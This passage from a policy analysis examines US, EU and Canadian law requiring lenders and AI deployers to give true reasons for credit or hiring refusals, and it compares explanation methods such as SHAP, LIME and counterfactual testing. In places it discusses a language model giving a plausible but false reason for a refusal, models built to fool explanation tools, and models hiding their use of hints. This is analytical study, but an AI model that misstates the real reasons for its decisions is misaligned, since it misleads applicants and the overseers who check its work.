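The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 anti-discrimination law, and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, require lenders in the United States to give applicants the real reasons for refusing them credit. A lender must announce its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The letter announcing a refusal, called an adverse action notice, must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them.

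Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. It is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or a qualifying score. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, adds in *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender based the decision on a scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

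This rule comes close to requiring faithfulness by law, since it forbids both false reasons and important omissions. If Ms Novak's bank were American, her first letter, which gave her debts as the reason, would break it. The CFPB puts truth ahead of plausibility, so a lender that marked someone down for the age of their car has to say so, even if nobody can see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

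The duty is narrower than faithfulness in two ways. The lender has to give only the principal reasons, and the CFPB thinks a list of more than four is unlikely to help anyone. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Ms Novak's letter could read "time in job", with no claim about steady income. This makes compliance easier to check, because the counterfactual test can show that a factor mattered but usually can't show why.

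The reasons a lender gives must also come from the evaluation that led to the refusal. If an applicant fails an automated score, the reasons must come from the factors in that score. If she passes it but a loan officer then refuses her, they must come from what the officer reviewed. A bank that scores applicants with a formula and has a chatbot write the letters could easily break this rule, because the chatbot may pick a sensible reason from the file that the formula never used. The bank also may not replace its own reasons with a list of what hurt the applicant's credit score or with the closest match on a standard form. In an example from Appendix C to the regulation, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

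### Reasons from a scorecard

These rules were written with scorecards in mind. The letter in the CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) states that the system gives each item of information a numerical value and that the applicant did not score enough points. Under the commentary, a lender using a scorecard can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

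Suppose a bank scores Ms Novak on four factors and the pass mark is 60.

| Factor | Ms Novak | Average of those who just passed | Her gap | Average of all applicants | Her gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 14 | 16 | −2 | 26 | −12 |
| Time in job | 5 | 17 | −12 | 15 | −10 |
| Income | 16 | 15 | +1 | 19 | −3 |
| Time at address | 15 | 13 | +2 | 13 | +2 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | −11 | 73 | −23 |

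The first method gives time in the job as the main reason, and the second gives her debts. Both methods are lawful, and neither answer is false. She is 10 points short, and she would have got the loan if her score for time in the job had matched the average among applicants who just passed, or if her score for debts had matched the average among all applicants. The choice of comparison group does harm only if the bank gives a single reason, because a letter that names both factors is accurate under either method.

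The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar. SHAP meets this requirement on a scorecard. Each factor adds or subtracts its own points regardless of the others, so SHAP in its usual form gives exactly the gaps in the table if the bank uses the same comparison group. Lenders who use SHAP to fill in their letters are therefore extending an officially approved calculation to models it was not designed for.

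### Factors that interact

The calculation doesn't work when the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a different model might start everyone at 95 points, then deduct 12 for a short time in the job and make a single deduction of 30 for high debt payments, a credit card close to its limit, or both. Ms Novak now has all three problems, so she scores 53 and fails, because the pass mark is still 60.

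- With lower debts alone, she still scores 53, because the card triggers the same deduction.
- With the card paid off alone, she still scores 53, because of the debts.
- With a longer time in the job alone, she scores 65 and gets the loan.

Compared with an applicant who has none of the problems, SHAP splits the 30 points equally between the debts and the card, 15 each, and gives the job 12. A letter with the top two reasons would leave out the job, the only problem she could have fixed on its own to get approved. She would also pass if she paid off both the debts and the card, but she couldn't tell from the letter that she needed to do both.

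It is unclear whether that letter would be lawful. The model used her debts, and financial strain lowered her score more than her job did, but halving the debts would have changed nothing. The official methods do not settle the question, because they compare separate scores with an average, and debts and card no longer have separate scores. A rival method cannot be shown to be "substantially similar" either, because the official methods give no result to compare it with. The regulation requires the principal reasons but does not define "principal" for a model like this one.

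*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) reports the best-known test of how well tools explain such models. It was run by FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and a Stanford team that included Blattner and Spiess. Seven technology companies applied their own tools to credit models of varying complexity, and the researchers also tried open-source tools such as SHAP and LIME. Each tool was used to identify the main drivers of individual refusals. The researchers then changed those factors and measured how much the predicted risk of default fell, which is a form of the counterfactual test. They also compared the tools' results with one another.

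The better tools identified factors that mattered, even in complicated models. But quality varied between tools, none was best at everything, and different tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal. This is moderately good news for lenders that use conventional machine learning, as long as they test their tool on their own model rather than rely on a product because it is well known. Nobody in the study was trying to hide anything, so it doesn't cover the models that other researchers have built to fool SHAP and LIME.

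### Letters written by a language model

A language model that reads an application and refuses it has no points to compare, and it is unclear which part of the commentary applies. The comments on scoring systems refer to factors "actually scored", and those on human judgement refer to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision". A language model doesn't score factors one by one and isn't a person, but the general requirement of accuracy still applies.

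The regulation requires the letter to give the principal reasons for the refusal, and a fact that was in the model's input but made no difference to the decision can hardly be one of them. A bank might argue that the model "considered" everything on the form, including the debts, so any true fact in the file could go in the letter. That reading would also make the accuracy rule nearly worthless.

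Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that no current method of explanation can meet the legal requirements for financial systems built on language models. They compare the methods with six regulatory frameworks, including those of the United States, the European Union and Hong Kong. Their case rests on three technical claims:

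- Exact SHAP is too slow, because the number of combinations it must try doubles with every word or word fragment in the input.
- LIME is unstable and can rank the reasons differently when it runs twice on the same application.
- A model's written reasoning is often a rationalization.

The first claim is true but proves less than they suggest. An application of 500 word fragments has 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to try. But a refusal letter names factors, not word fragments. A form with 20 entries has about a million combinations, and lenders can estimate SHAP values from a small sample of them. LIME's instability is a real problem for a bank that must give each applicant a single answer. The bank could make the answer repeatable by using the same random numbers each time, but this would not make it more accurate.

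For the third claim, Guo and colleagues rely on Turpin's experiment with early chatbots and Anthropic's with models trained to exploit hints. Both found much less disclosure than Young did in ordinary recent models. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a bank can't rely on a model's own account without checking it. Guo and colleagues also cite $5 trillion in outstanding US consumer credit to show the scale of the problem, but that figure mostly counts loans that lenders granted. The number of refusals would be more relevant.

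Guo and colleagues call present practice "regulatory compliance theater" and want either better methods or limits on where firms use these models. A more modest option for a bank is to ignore the model's explanation, test how changing each entry in the application affects the decision, and name in the refusal letter the entries whose change produces an approval. The regulation prescribes no particular method, so this seems permissible.

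It would still fail in some cases. An applicant like Mr Lind, who needed to fix two things at once, would get a letter with no reasons unless the bank also tested pairs of changes. And if a model refuses the same application in six runs out of ten, part of the true reason is chance. No sample letter covers this, and a bank that found such a case should question the decision before considering how to word the letter.

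### The circulars and the 2026 amendments

The CFPB addressed opaque models in two circulars, which state how it reads the law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their technology is too complicated for them to understand. A footnote added that tools such as SHAP and LIME only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate. The CFPB warned that this might be impossible for some models.

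Circular 2023-03 dealt with vague reasons and standard forms. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of the kind of shop they used, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too general.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal has a limited effect because the circulars only interpreted a regulation that is still in force. The official commentary still requires accurate reasons, and Appendix C still forbids checking the closest reason on the sample form when it isn't the actual one. But lenders and examiners no longer have a plain statement that a bank must validate its explanation tool. A lawyer can still derive that requirement from the duty of accuracy, but a bank can now dispute it.

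The CFPB has since changed Regulation B itself, though none of the changes concern refusal letters. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the final rule of April 2026, which took effect on 21 July, removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The end of the effects test still changes the letters' value as evidence. Under that test, a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if its rule hit one group harder and it could not justify the rule. A regulator could start from the approval rates and didn't need to know what had driven any one decision. The CFPB now holds that ECOA forbids only intentional discrimination. Refusing an applicant because of her religion is still illegal, but a gap in approval rates caused by postcodes is no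 longer enough to show a violation of the federal rule. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know which factors the lender used and why, and the letter is one of the few clues an applicant gets. However, a lender now has slightly less to fear from honestly giving a postcode as a reason.

A lawsuit may overturn the change. Two fair-lending groups and two analytics firms sued in May 2026, arguing that the CFPB had no power to drop the test. They did not ask the court to suspend the new rule during the case, so lenders must follow it. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027 and expects the loser to appeal.

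### Who checks the reasons

No one routinely checks whether the reasons in refusal letters are true. An examiner can easily see that a letter is missing, late or vague. To find out whether a reason is false, someone has to rerun the model or recalculate the score, which is possible only if the lender has kept the exact version of the model that made the decision. Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application and the stated reasons for 25 months, but these records only allow an examiner to compare letters with files, not to repeat the decision.

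Applicants can sue under ECOA for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But Ms Novak has no way of knowing that her letter is false, so she is unlikely to sue. Her best chance of examining the model is through court-ordered evidence, which she can get only after suing. A class action could spread the cost, but the law caps punitive damages for a whole class at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. For 10,000 applicants, that is at most $50 each. A large bank would probably fear the publicity and legal fees more than the punitive damages.

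A bank that sends a letter giving a false reason for refusal may also have a defence. Regulation B excuses mechanical, electronic and clerical errors if the lender can show that they were unintentional and that it had reasonable procedures to prevent them. A wrong reason from a language model might count as an electronic error. But a bank that had never tested its letters against its model would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable, so banks have a practical reason to run such tests.

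States can investigate without waiting for an applicant to suspect something. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, over its automated underwriting. The attorney general's main complaint was that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. One model had used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state also faulted the company's refusal notices. The case shows that a state can examine a lender's internal rules and data, but it didn't set a standard for how closely a stated reason must match a model's behaviour.

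### What bank supervisors ask about explanations

Supervisors also examine how banks manage their models, whether or not anyone complains. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one of several ways to assess whether a model's design is sound. It contains no test of whether an explanation is true. The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of the law.

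A footnote excludes generative AI, so the guidance does not cover a language model that refuses loans. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same text in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and cancelled its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. But a month later, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) highlighted a report in which the OCC expected banks to consider generative AI for "material financial decisions" and listed "lack of explainability" among the problems. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported that regulators were asking banks how they used AI but had not yet told them what to do.

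The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, introduced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is the current administration's name for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative systems and agents, and the uses it covers include credit decisions (OCC, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of about ten factors a bank could consider when it rates the risk of a particular use. AI doesn't change the bank's legal duties, but its opacity may make outcomes harder to explain. The framework creates no new requirements. Examiners could use it to ask how a bank knows that its refusal letters are accurate, but they don't have to.

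Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's AI guidance for banks ignores the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal by AI and independent audits of lending models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) already largely guarantees the explanation. The audits would add much more if auditors tested the reasons in refusal letters instead of only checking that each letter gave some.

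State agencies also matter because they supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In September their umbrella organisation published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), goes further on explainability in its *Guideline E-23*, which covers AI and applies to all federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. Before deploying an AI model, the institution should consider how explainable the model must be and whether a "black box" model needs other controls. It should then set explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's autonomy and its effect on customers, and have someone independent of the developers review the model. OSFI added some of this after firms asked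 for more guidance.

A Canadian bank that follows E-23 will have to decide in advance what its model must be able to explain, which its American competitors can more easily avoid. But the bank sets these requirements itself. It could require only that the model give a written reason for every refusal, and meet that standard without ever changing an entry on an application to test whether the reason was true.

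## A refused phone contract: the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. It began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found her not creditworthy enough.

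CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had already sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that she could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at the score, and that the agency had broken the GDPR.

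After losing in court, the agency gave CK no further information, even though the ruling was final. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the agency had already explained enough. CK then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court, which noticed that the score the agency had sent her indicated very good credit standing, even though the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

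The agency may have calculated two results and explained only the one that did not decide CK's case. Its statement about equal weighting could then be true of the calculation it explained but irrelevant to the one that led to the refusal. CK could see something was wrong because the explanation supported approval. Ms Novak would get no such warning from her false letter, because it gives her debts as the reason, which fits a refusal.

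### The procedure "actually applied"

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make them if a contract requires it, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly agrees. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about what the processing means for her.

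The Court of Justice had already ruled in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score falls under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). A credit agency then can't avoid the article by objecting that it only supplies the score and that the phone company makes the decision.

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether Article 15 covers the reasons for one person's result or only the general workings of the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the dispute to 2017. Some scholars pointed out that the words "explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. Selbst and Powles replied that the GDPR's rights, taken together, required an explanation in practice. Courts differed too. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court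 held that a company had to disclose only the weights it used across all cases.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a "genuine right" to learn how the mechanism works and how it produced her result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. But the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

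The Court added that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Ms Novak's bank could therefore run the counterfactual test and tell her that she would have been approved with three years in the job, but still refused with half the debt payments. This is probably the most honest explanation a bank can give of a language model's decision, since nobody can write down the principles such a model applies. But the bank can still choose which changes to mention, as Bordt and colleagues warned.

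### Who can check the explanation

The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness, because a true account of some other calculation would not satisfy them. The Court said that if the agency really had calculated two results, it would have to explain the procedure behind the one that led to the refusal, and why the two differed.

The standard is less strict about how much each factor mattered. The explanation must let CK understand which of her data the system used, but a system can use data that make no difference to the result. A letter telling Ms Novak only that the model used her income, debts and time in the job would be accurate but almost useless. The duty to explain the result ought to rule out such a letter, though the judgment doesn't say how precise the explanation must be.

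The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to determine whether the decision was based on what the agency told her. Otherwise, it warned, any company could supply false information and the right would be worthless. The Court of Justice did not directly answer this. It restated what the explanation must contain and noted that another part of Article 15 lets people check that their personal data are correct. That helps Ms Novak find out whether the bank recorded her income correctly, but not whether her income had anything to do with the refusal.

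An expert appointed by the Vienna court had drawn up a list that would have made checking possible. The agency would have to disclose:

- the personal data it used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value it gave CK on each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

Suppose an agency gives an applicant 90 points for her age, 80 for her address and 10 for her sex, and states that the three count equally. Her score should be the average, 60. If the phone company received a score of 32, the statement is false, but she can discover this only if she knows the three values and that score.

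A match would prove little, because many formulas give the same score for one person. So the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. A formula invented to fit her case would be unlikely to fit all of them.

The Court neither adopted nor rejected this list. It objected to formulas because an ordinary person can't understand them. That is true, but an expert needs a formula, rather than a paragraph of plain language, to recalculate a score. CK needed both a short explanation for herself and the technical details for someone able to test it.

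### Trade secrets

Agencies are reluctant to hand over those details. Newman (2025) reported in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain automated profiling 'procedures'* that this was the first case in which EU judges had to resolve the conflict between the right of access and the secrecy of automated profiling. Austrian law had largely favoured companies by excluding access, as a rule, wherever it would endanger a trade secret.

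The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that believes its explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

This gives the formula to someone independent who could check it. But the Court asks that person only to weigh interests, although the Vienna court had asked whether the authority should also verify that the company's information was accurate. The GDPR lets authorities demand all the information they need for their tasks, so an authority that wanted to recalculate a score could probably do so.

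This procedure also applies only if a company claims that something is secret. A company that sends a plausible but false letter instead doesn't have to hand anything over unless the recipient complains and the authority investigates. If a language model made the decision, the formula would be billions of numbers that reveal little to a reader, so the authority would learn more by asking the bank to run matched applications.

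### Austria after the ruling

The Court of Justice interpreted the law but left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must disclose. The outcome of CK's case does not appear to be public.

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority sent a circular to the trade association for credit agencies, saying it would apply a high standard from then on (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). A general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and an agency's answer had to address the particular person's case. Agencies that invoked trade secrets might have to submit the information to the authority. The authority warned that it could fine companies that failed to comply, even if their directors did not know about the violation. It did not say in the circular how it would check whether an explanation was true.

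Later cases have enforced the duty to explain. The privacy group noyb (2025) published a decision in which the authority found that a company had broken Articles 15 and 22 by automatically calculating a score called the RiskIndicator and passing it on. The company had not told the man concerned that an automated decision existed, or given him meaningful information about its logic. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a similar ruling against a credit agency that denied making automated decisions. The court held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if other companies rely on it substantially when deciding on contracts.

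Both companies failed at the first step by not acknowledging the automated decision. Neither case shows how an authority would respond to a detailed, convincing but false explanation.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, also entitles European borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment. Górski notes that automated processing only has to be "involved", so Ms Novak could use this right even if a loan officer had made the final decision. The directive's wording is close to the GDPR's, so courts will probably read it in light of CK's case.

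### Three criticisms from 2026

Several researchers doubt that the explanations companies can produce will deliver what the Court promised. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which finds that most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. The three had tried to make that connection in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), which derives requirements for explanations from European law. The review's finding is discouraging for a bank looking for a ready-made method, but it concerns research papers, not the letters people receive.

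Górski, a Polish scholar, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a company can comply formally while telling the customer nothing she can act on. Most people can do little with a statement that their age contributed 40% to a refusal. Even lawyers in earlier studies, including Górski's own, were unsure how to interpret the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP.

He wants companies to add a justification, which sets out the facts of the case and the relevant rules and connects them with an argument. He argues that courts already work this way. Intuition or mood may sway a judge, but people expect reasons that support the judgment, not a record of the judge's brain activity. He suggests that a language model could write such justifications for lenders, using the case file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against errors.

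Górski is right that raw scores are a poor answer to an applicant. But Ms Novak's false letter already fits his description of a good justification, because it cites a correct fact and a sensible lending principle and connects them in an argument. Refuting a judge's reasons on appeal might get the judgment overturned, but if she shows the bank that her debts are manageable, it can refuse her again because of her job. Justifications would protect her much better if the bank were bound by the reasons it gave.

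The third criticism is mathematical. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask whether popular kinds of explanation can show that a decision was wrong. They call a refusal wrong in one sense if the applicant would have repaid, and in another if her true chance of repaying, given the facts on the form, was above the bank's cut-off.

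Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a man who has been in his job for 11 months and tells him that he would have got it with 12. He replies that one month shouldn't matter. If he is right, his application and the hypothetical one deserve the same answer, so the bank's model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be approving the hypothetical one, in which case his refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, even when the applicant's intuition is sound, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar applications.

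LIME does worse. If it indicates that a higher income lowered someone's chances, and this makes no sense, it shows at most that the model's estimate is wrong for that person or someone similar, and the error may not change any decision. Even that conclusion holds only if LIME imitates the model closely enough. Anchors, a method that looks for facts sufficient to determine the decision, can reveal a wrong decision for the applicant or someone similar, but not whether it is the applicant's own.

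*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) finds that explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if..." are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that such explanations are not informative without further assumptions, such as that the result is stable under small changes. Without such an assumption, an applicant who would be approved with debt payments of 600 euros might be refused at 610.

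### The best reply

These proofs concern whether a decision was wrong, not whether its explanation was false. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave an applicant unable to show that she would have repaid. But she may still learn from it that the bank used a fact it had no right to use, and she can object to that without proving anything about repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

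Their own reading of the GDPR is also the best answer to the pessimists. They argue that the right to an explanation was never limited to the output of tools like LIME, and that the law arguably already entitles people to better evidence. They propose three kinds:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The bank trains, say, 100 models by the same process, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve him. Whichever answer is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong about him.
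- **Wrong data.** The applicant sees what the bank recorded about him and can test whether the correct figures would have changed the result.
- **New evidence.** He can submit relevant facts that the form never asked for.

At least 40 of the 100 models misjudge the man, but that doesn't necessarily mean his actual refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusal was correct, the 40 mistaken models are the ones that approved him. The disagreement is still a good reason for a person to review his case.

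The legal argument is strongest for the other two, since Article 15 gives people access to their data and Article 22 lets them express their point of view. The argument for a right to query the model, or to learn how other models would have decided, is more speculative because it relies on a recital's duty to minimise errors. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that all this could be expensive and expose business secrets, but answer that a company unable to support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

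Querying the model would also let applicants check the explanation, a use that Freiesleben and colleagues do not discuss. Ms Novak could first enter her application unchanged to see whether the model refuses it as the bank did. She could then halve the debt payments in the application, see that the model still refuses it, and know that the first letter had misled her.

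## The EU AI Act: clear explanations without a test of faithfulness

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers automated decisions, so it may not help a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who weighed a computer's ranking against his own impression. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people in that position a right to an explanation. It also requires companies to write several other explanations before they reject anyone.

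Most of these duties cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, among them hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and public benefits. The provider of such a system has to establish that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it, much as the maker of a lift does. Five provisions require someone to explain the system or its decisions, or to keep records that could help:

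| Provision | Who writes | Who reads | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Authorities and outside assessors | Clear and comprehensive, and must demonstrate compliance |
| Logs (Article 12) | The system, automatically | Provider, deployer, authorities | Enough events to trace how the system operated |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | Concise, complete, correct and clear |
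| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider supplies tools and guidance | The deployer's staff | Staff must be able to interpret outputs correctly |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | The person affected | Clear and meaningful |

### Where the Act asks for truth

Under Article 86, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The most sensible reading is that the explanation must be true, because a reason that played no part in a decision can't be one of its main elements. Ms Novak's false letter therefore did not meet the requirement, even though it was clear and meaningful to her. But Article 86 provides no way to find out whether an explanation is true.

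In *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) compare the final text of Article 86 with the European Parliament's more specific draft. The draft entitled people to the decision's "main parameters" and "the related input data", and tied the explanation to the provider's duty of transparency under Article 13. Negotiators dropped all three. Hospes and colleagues argue that the deployer must still name the main factors and explain how they contributed, because recital 171 describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. They also cite a contrary view from the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who thinks Article 86 does not generally cover which features had the most influence, unless these count as main elements of the decision.

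Article 13 is stricter, since it requires the provider's instructions to be "correct" and "complete" (the European Commission's *Article 13* page has the current wording). But this requirement doesn't cover what the system writes about an individual applicant. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider that advertises a written summary as "the reasons for the score" without having checked it has arguably broken this rule, and would be safer promising less.

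Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the system be able to interpret its output correctly and override it, which is hard if the explanation they see is false. Article 12 requires automatic logs of events, but these need not include reasons. An examiner could still repeat the decision with one fact changed if the log contained the application, the model version and the settings.

Annex IV comes closest to requiring a test. Under it, the technical documentation must include the provider's test reports and the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include transparency under Article 13, so a provider that relies on written summaries to make its system transparent ought to have measured whether they are correct. One could also argue that a summary is itself an output, because the Act's definition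 of an AI system lists "content" among the outputs, so the general duty of accuracy in Article 15 covers it. Both arguments seem sound to me as readings of the text, but a provider can answer that it tested whether users understood the summaries. No provision names faithfulness, prescribes the counterfactual test or sets a pass mark.

### Scoring the methods against the law

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to supply what the wording lacks. A lawyer among them worked out from the articles and recitals which properties each kind of explanation needs:

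| Property of the explanation | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11, Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no factor that had no influence | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Omits no factor that had influence | Required | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Within reason | Required |
| Stays similar for similar cases | Required | Required | Required |
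| Resists manipulation | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Is short | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Is detailed | Not required | Not required | Required |

The first three rows make up faithfulness, the next two robustness and the last two complexity. This makes faithfulness a legal requirement everywhere, which is a reasonable interpretation of Article 86 but goes well beyond its wording.

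Sovrano and colleagues then graded ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property and converted the grades to fractions, so that 5 became 1.0 and 3 became 0.6. Within each of the three groups they averaged the grades, giving less weight to properties that the law only partly requires. The final score is the average of the groups:

score = (faithfulness + robustness + complexity) ÷ 3

SHAP ranks first for Article 86, with an average of (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.80. The last row of the next table is an invented letter that tells every rejected applicant "your experience was insufficient". I gave it the lowest grade for faithfulness, but the highest for everything else because it is short, never varies and can't be manipulated.

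| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Same letter for everyone | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The useless letter ranks second because averaging the grades lets brevity make up for falsehood. No applicant would accept a false explanation because it was short. It would be better to require a minimum grade for each mandatory property. That rule would also count against Anchors, which has the lowest possible grade for stability and so may give different reasons when run twice on the same case.

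The grades are expert opinion. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every one after reading the literature, without running experiments. SHAP gets full marks for faithfulness and 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, although Slack and colleagues built models that fooled it in most cases. If its two relevant faithfulness grades were 3 instead of 5, SHAP would fall from first place into a four-way tie for second. Sovrano and colleagues checked that the rankings hold under small changes to the legal weights, but didn't do the same for the grades.

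They state that a high score doesn't prove compliance and that the scores only compare the ten methods with one another. The framework is most useful as a checklist for a meeting between lawyers and engineers. None of the ten methods is a language model's account of itself, so a company that relies on self-explanations can't look up a score for them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave companies more time to prepare by amending the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. For the uses in Annex III, it postponed the application of Articles 11 to 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the recitals are late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

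The Omnibus did not change the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A rejected applicant who invokes Article 86 today is therefore probably not entitled to an explanation, even though the right is formally in force.

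Two national courts have already asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. In one case, C-806/24, a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he replied that its automatic calculation of fees fell under the article (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). This looks like a poor test case because billing isn't among the uses listed in Annex III. Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) concluded that neither case could succeed on Article 86, at least not yet.

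The Omnibus also exempts some older systems. If a provider sold the first unit of a system before the new date, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply only once the design changes significantly. Under the recitals, the provider may keep selling further units of the same system. A hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be sold in 2030, unchanged and exempt. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer using such a tool would apparently not have to give an explanation under Article 86 either. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may have less effect on tools built on language models, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and a new model would probably count as a significant change.

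Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which the Commission has not yet designed. Many vendors of hiring software are small, so the form's questions about explanations could matter more in practice than Annex IV.

### A rejected job application

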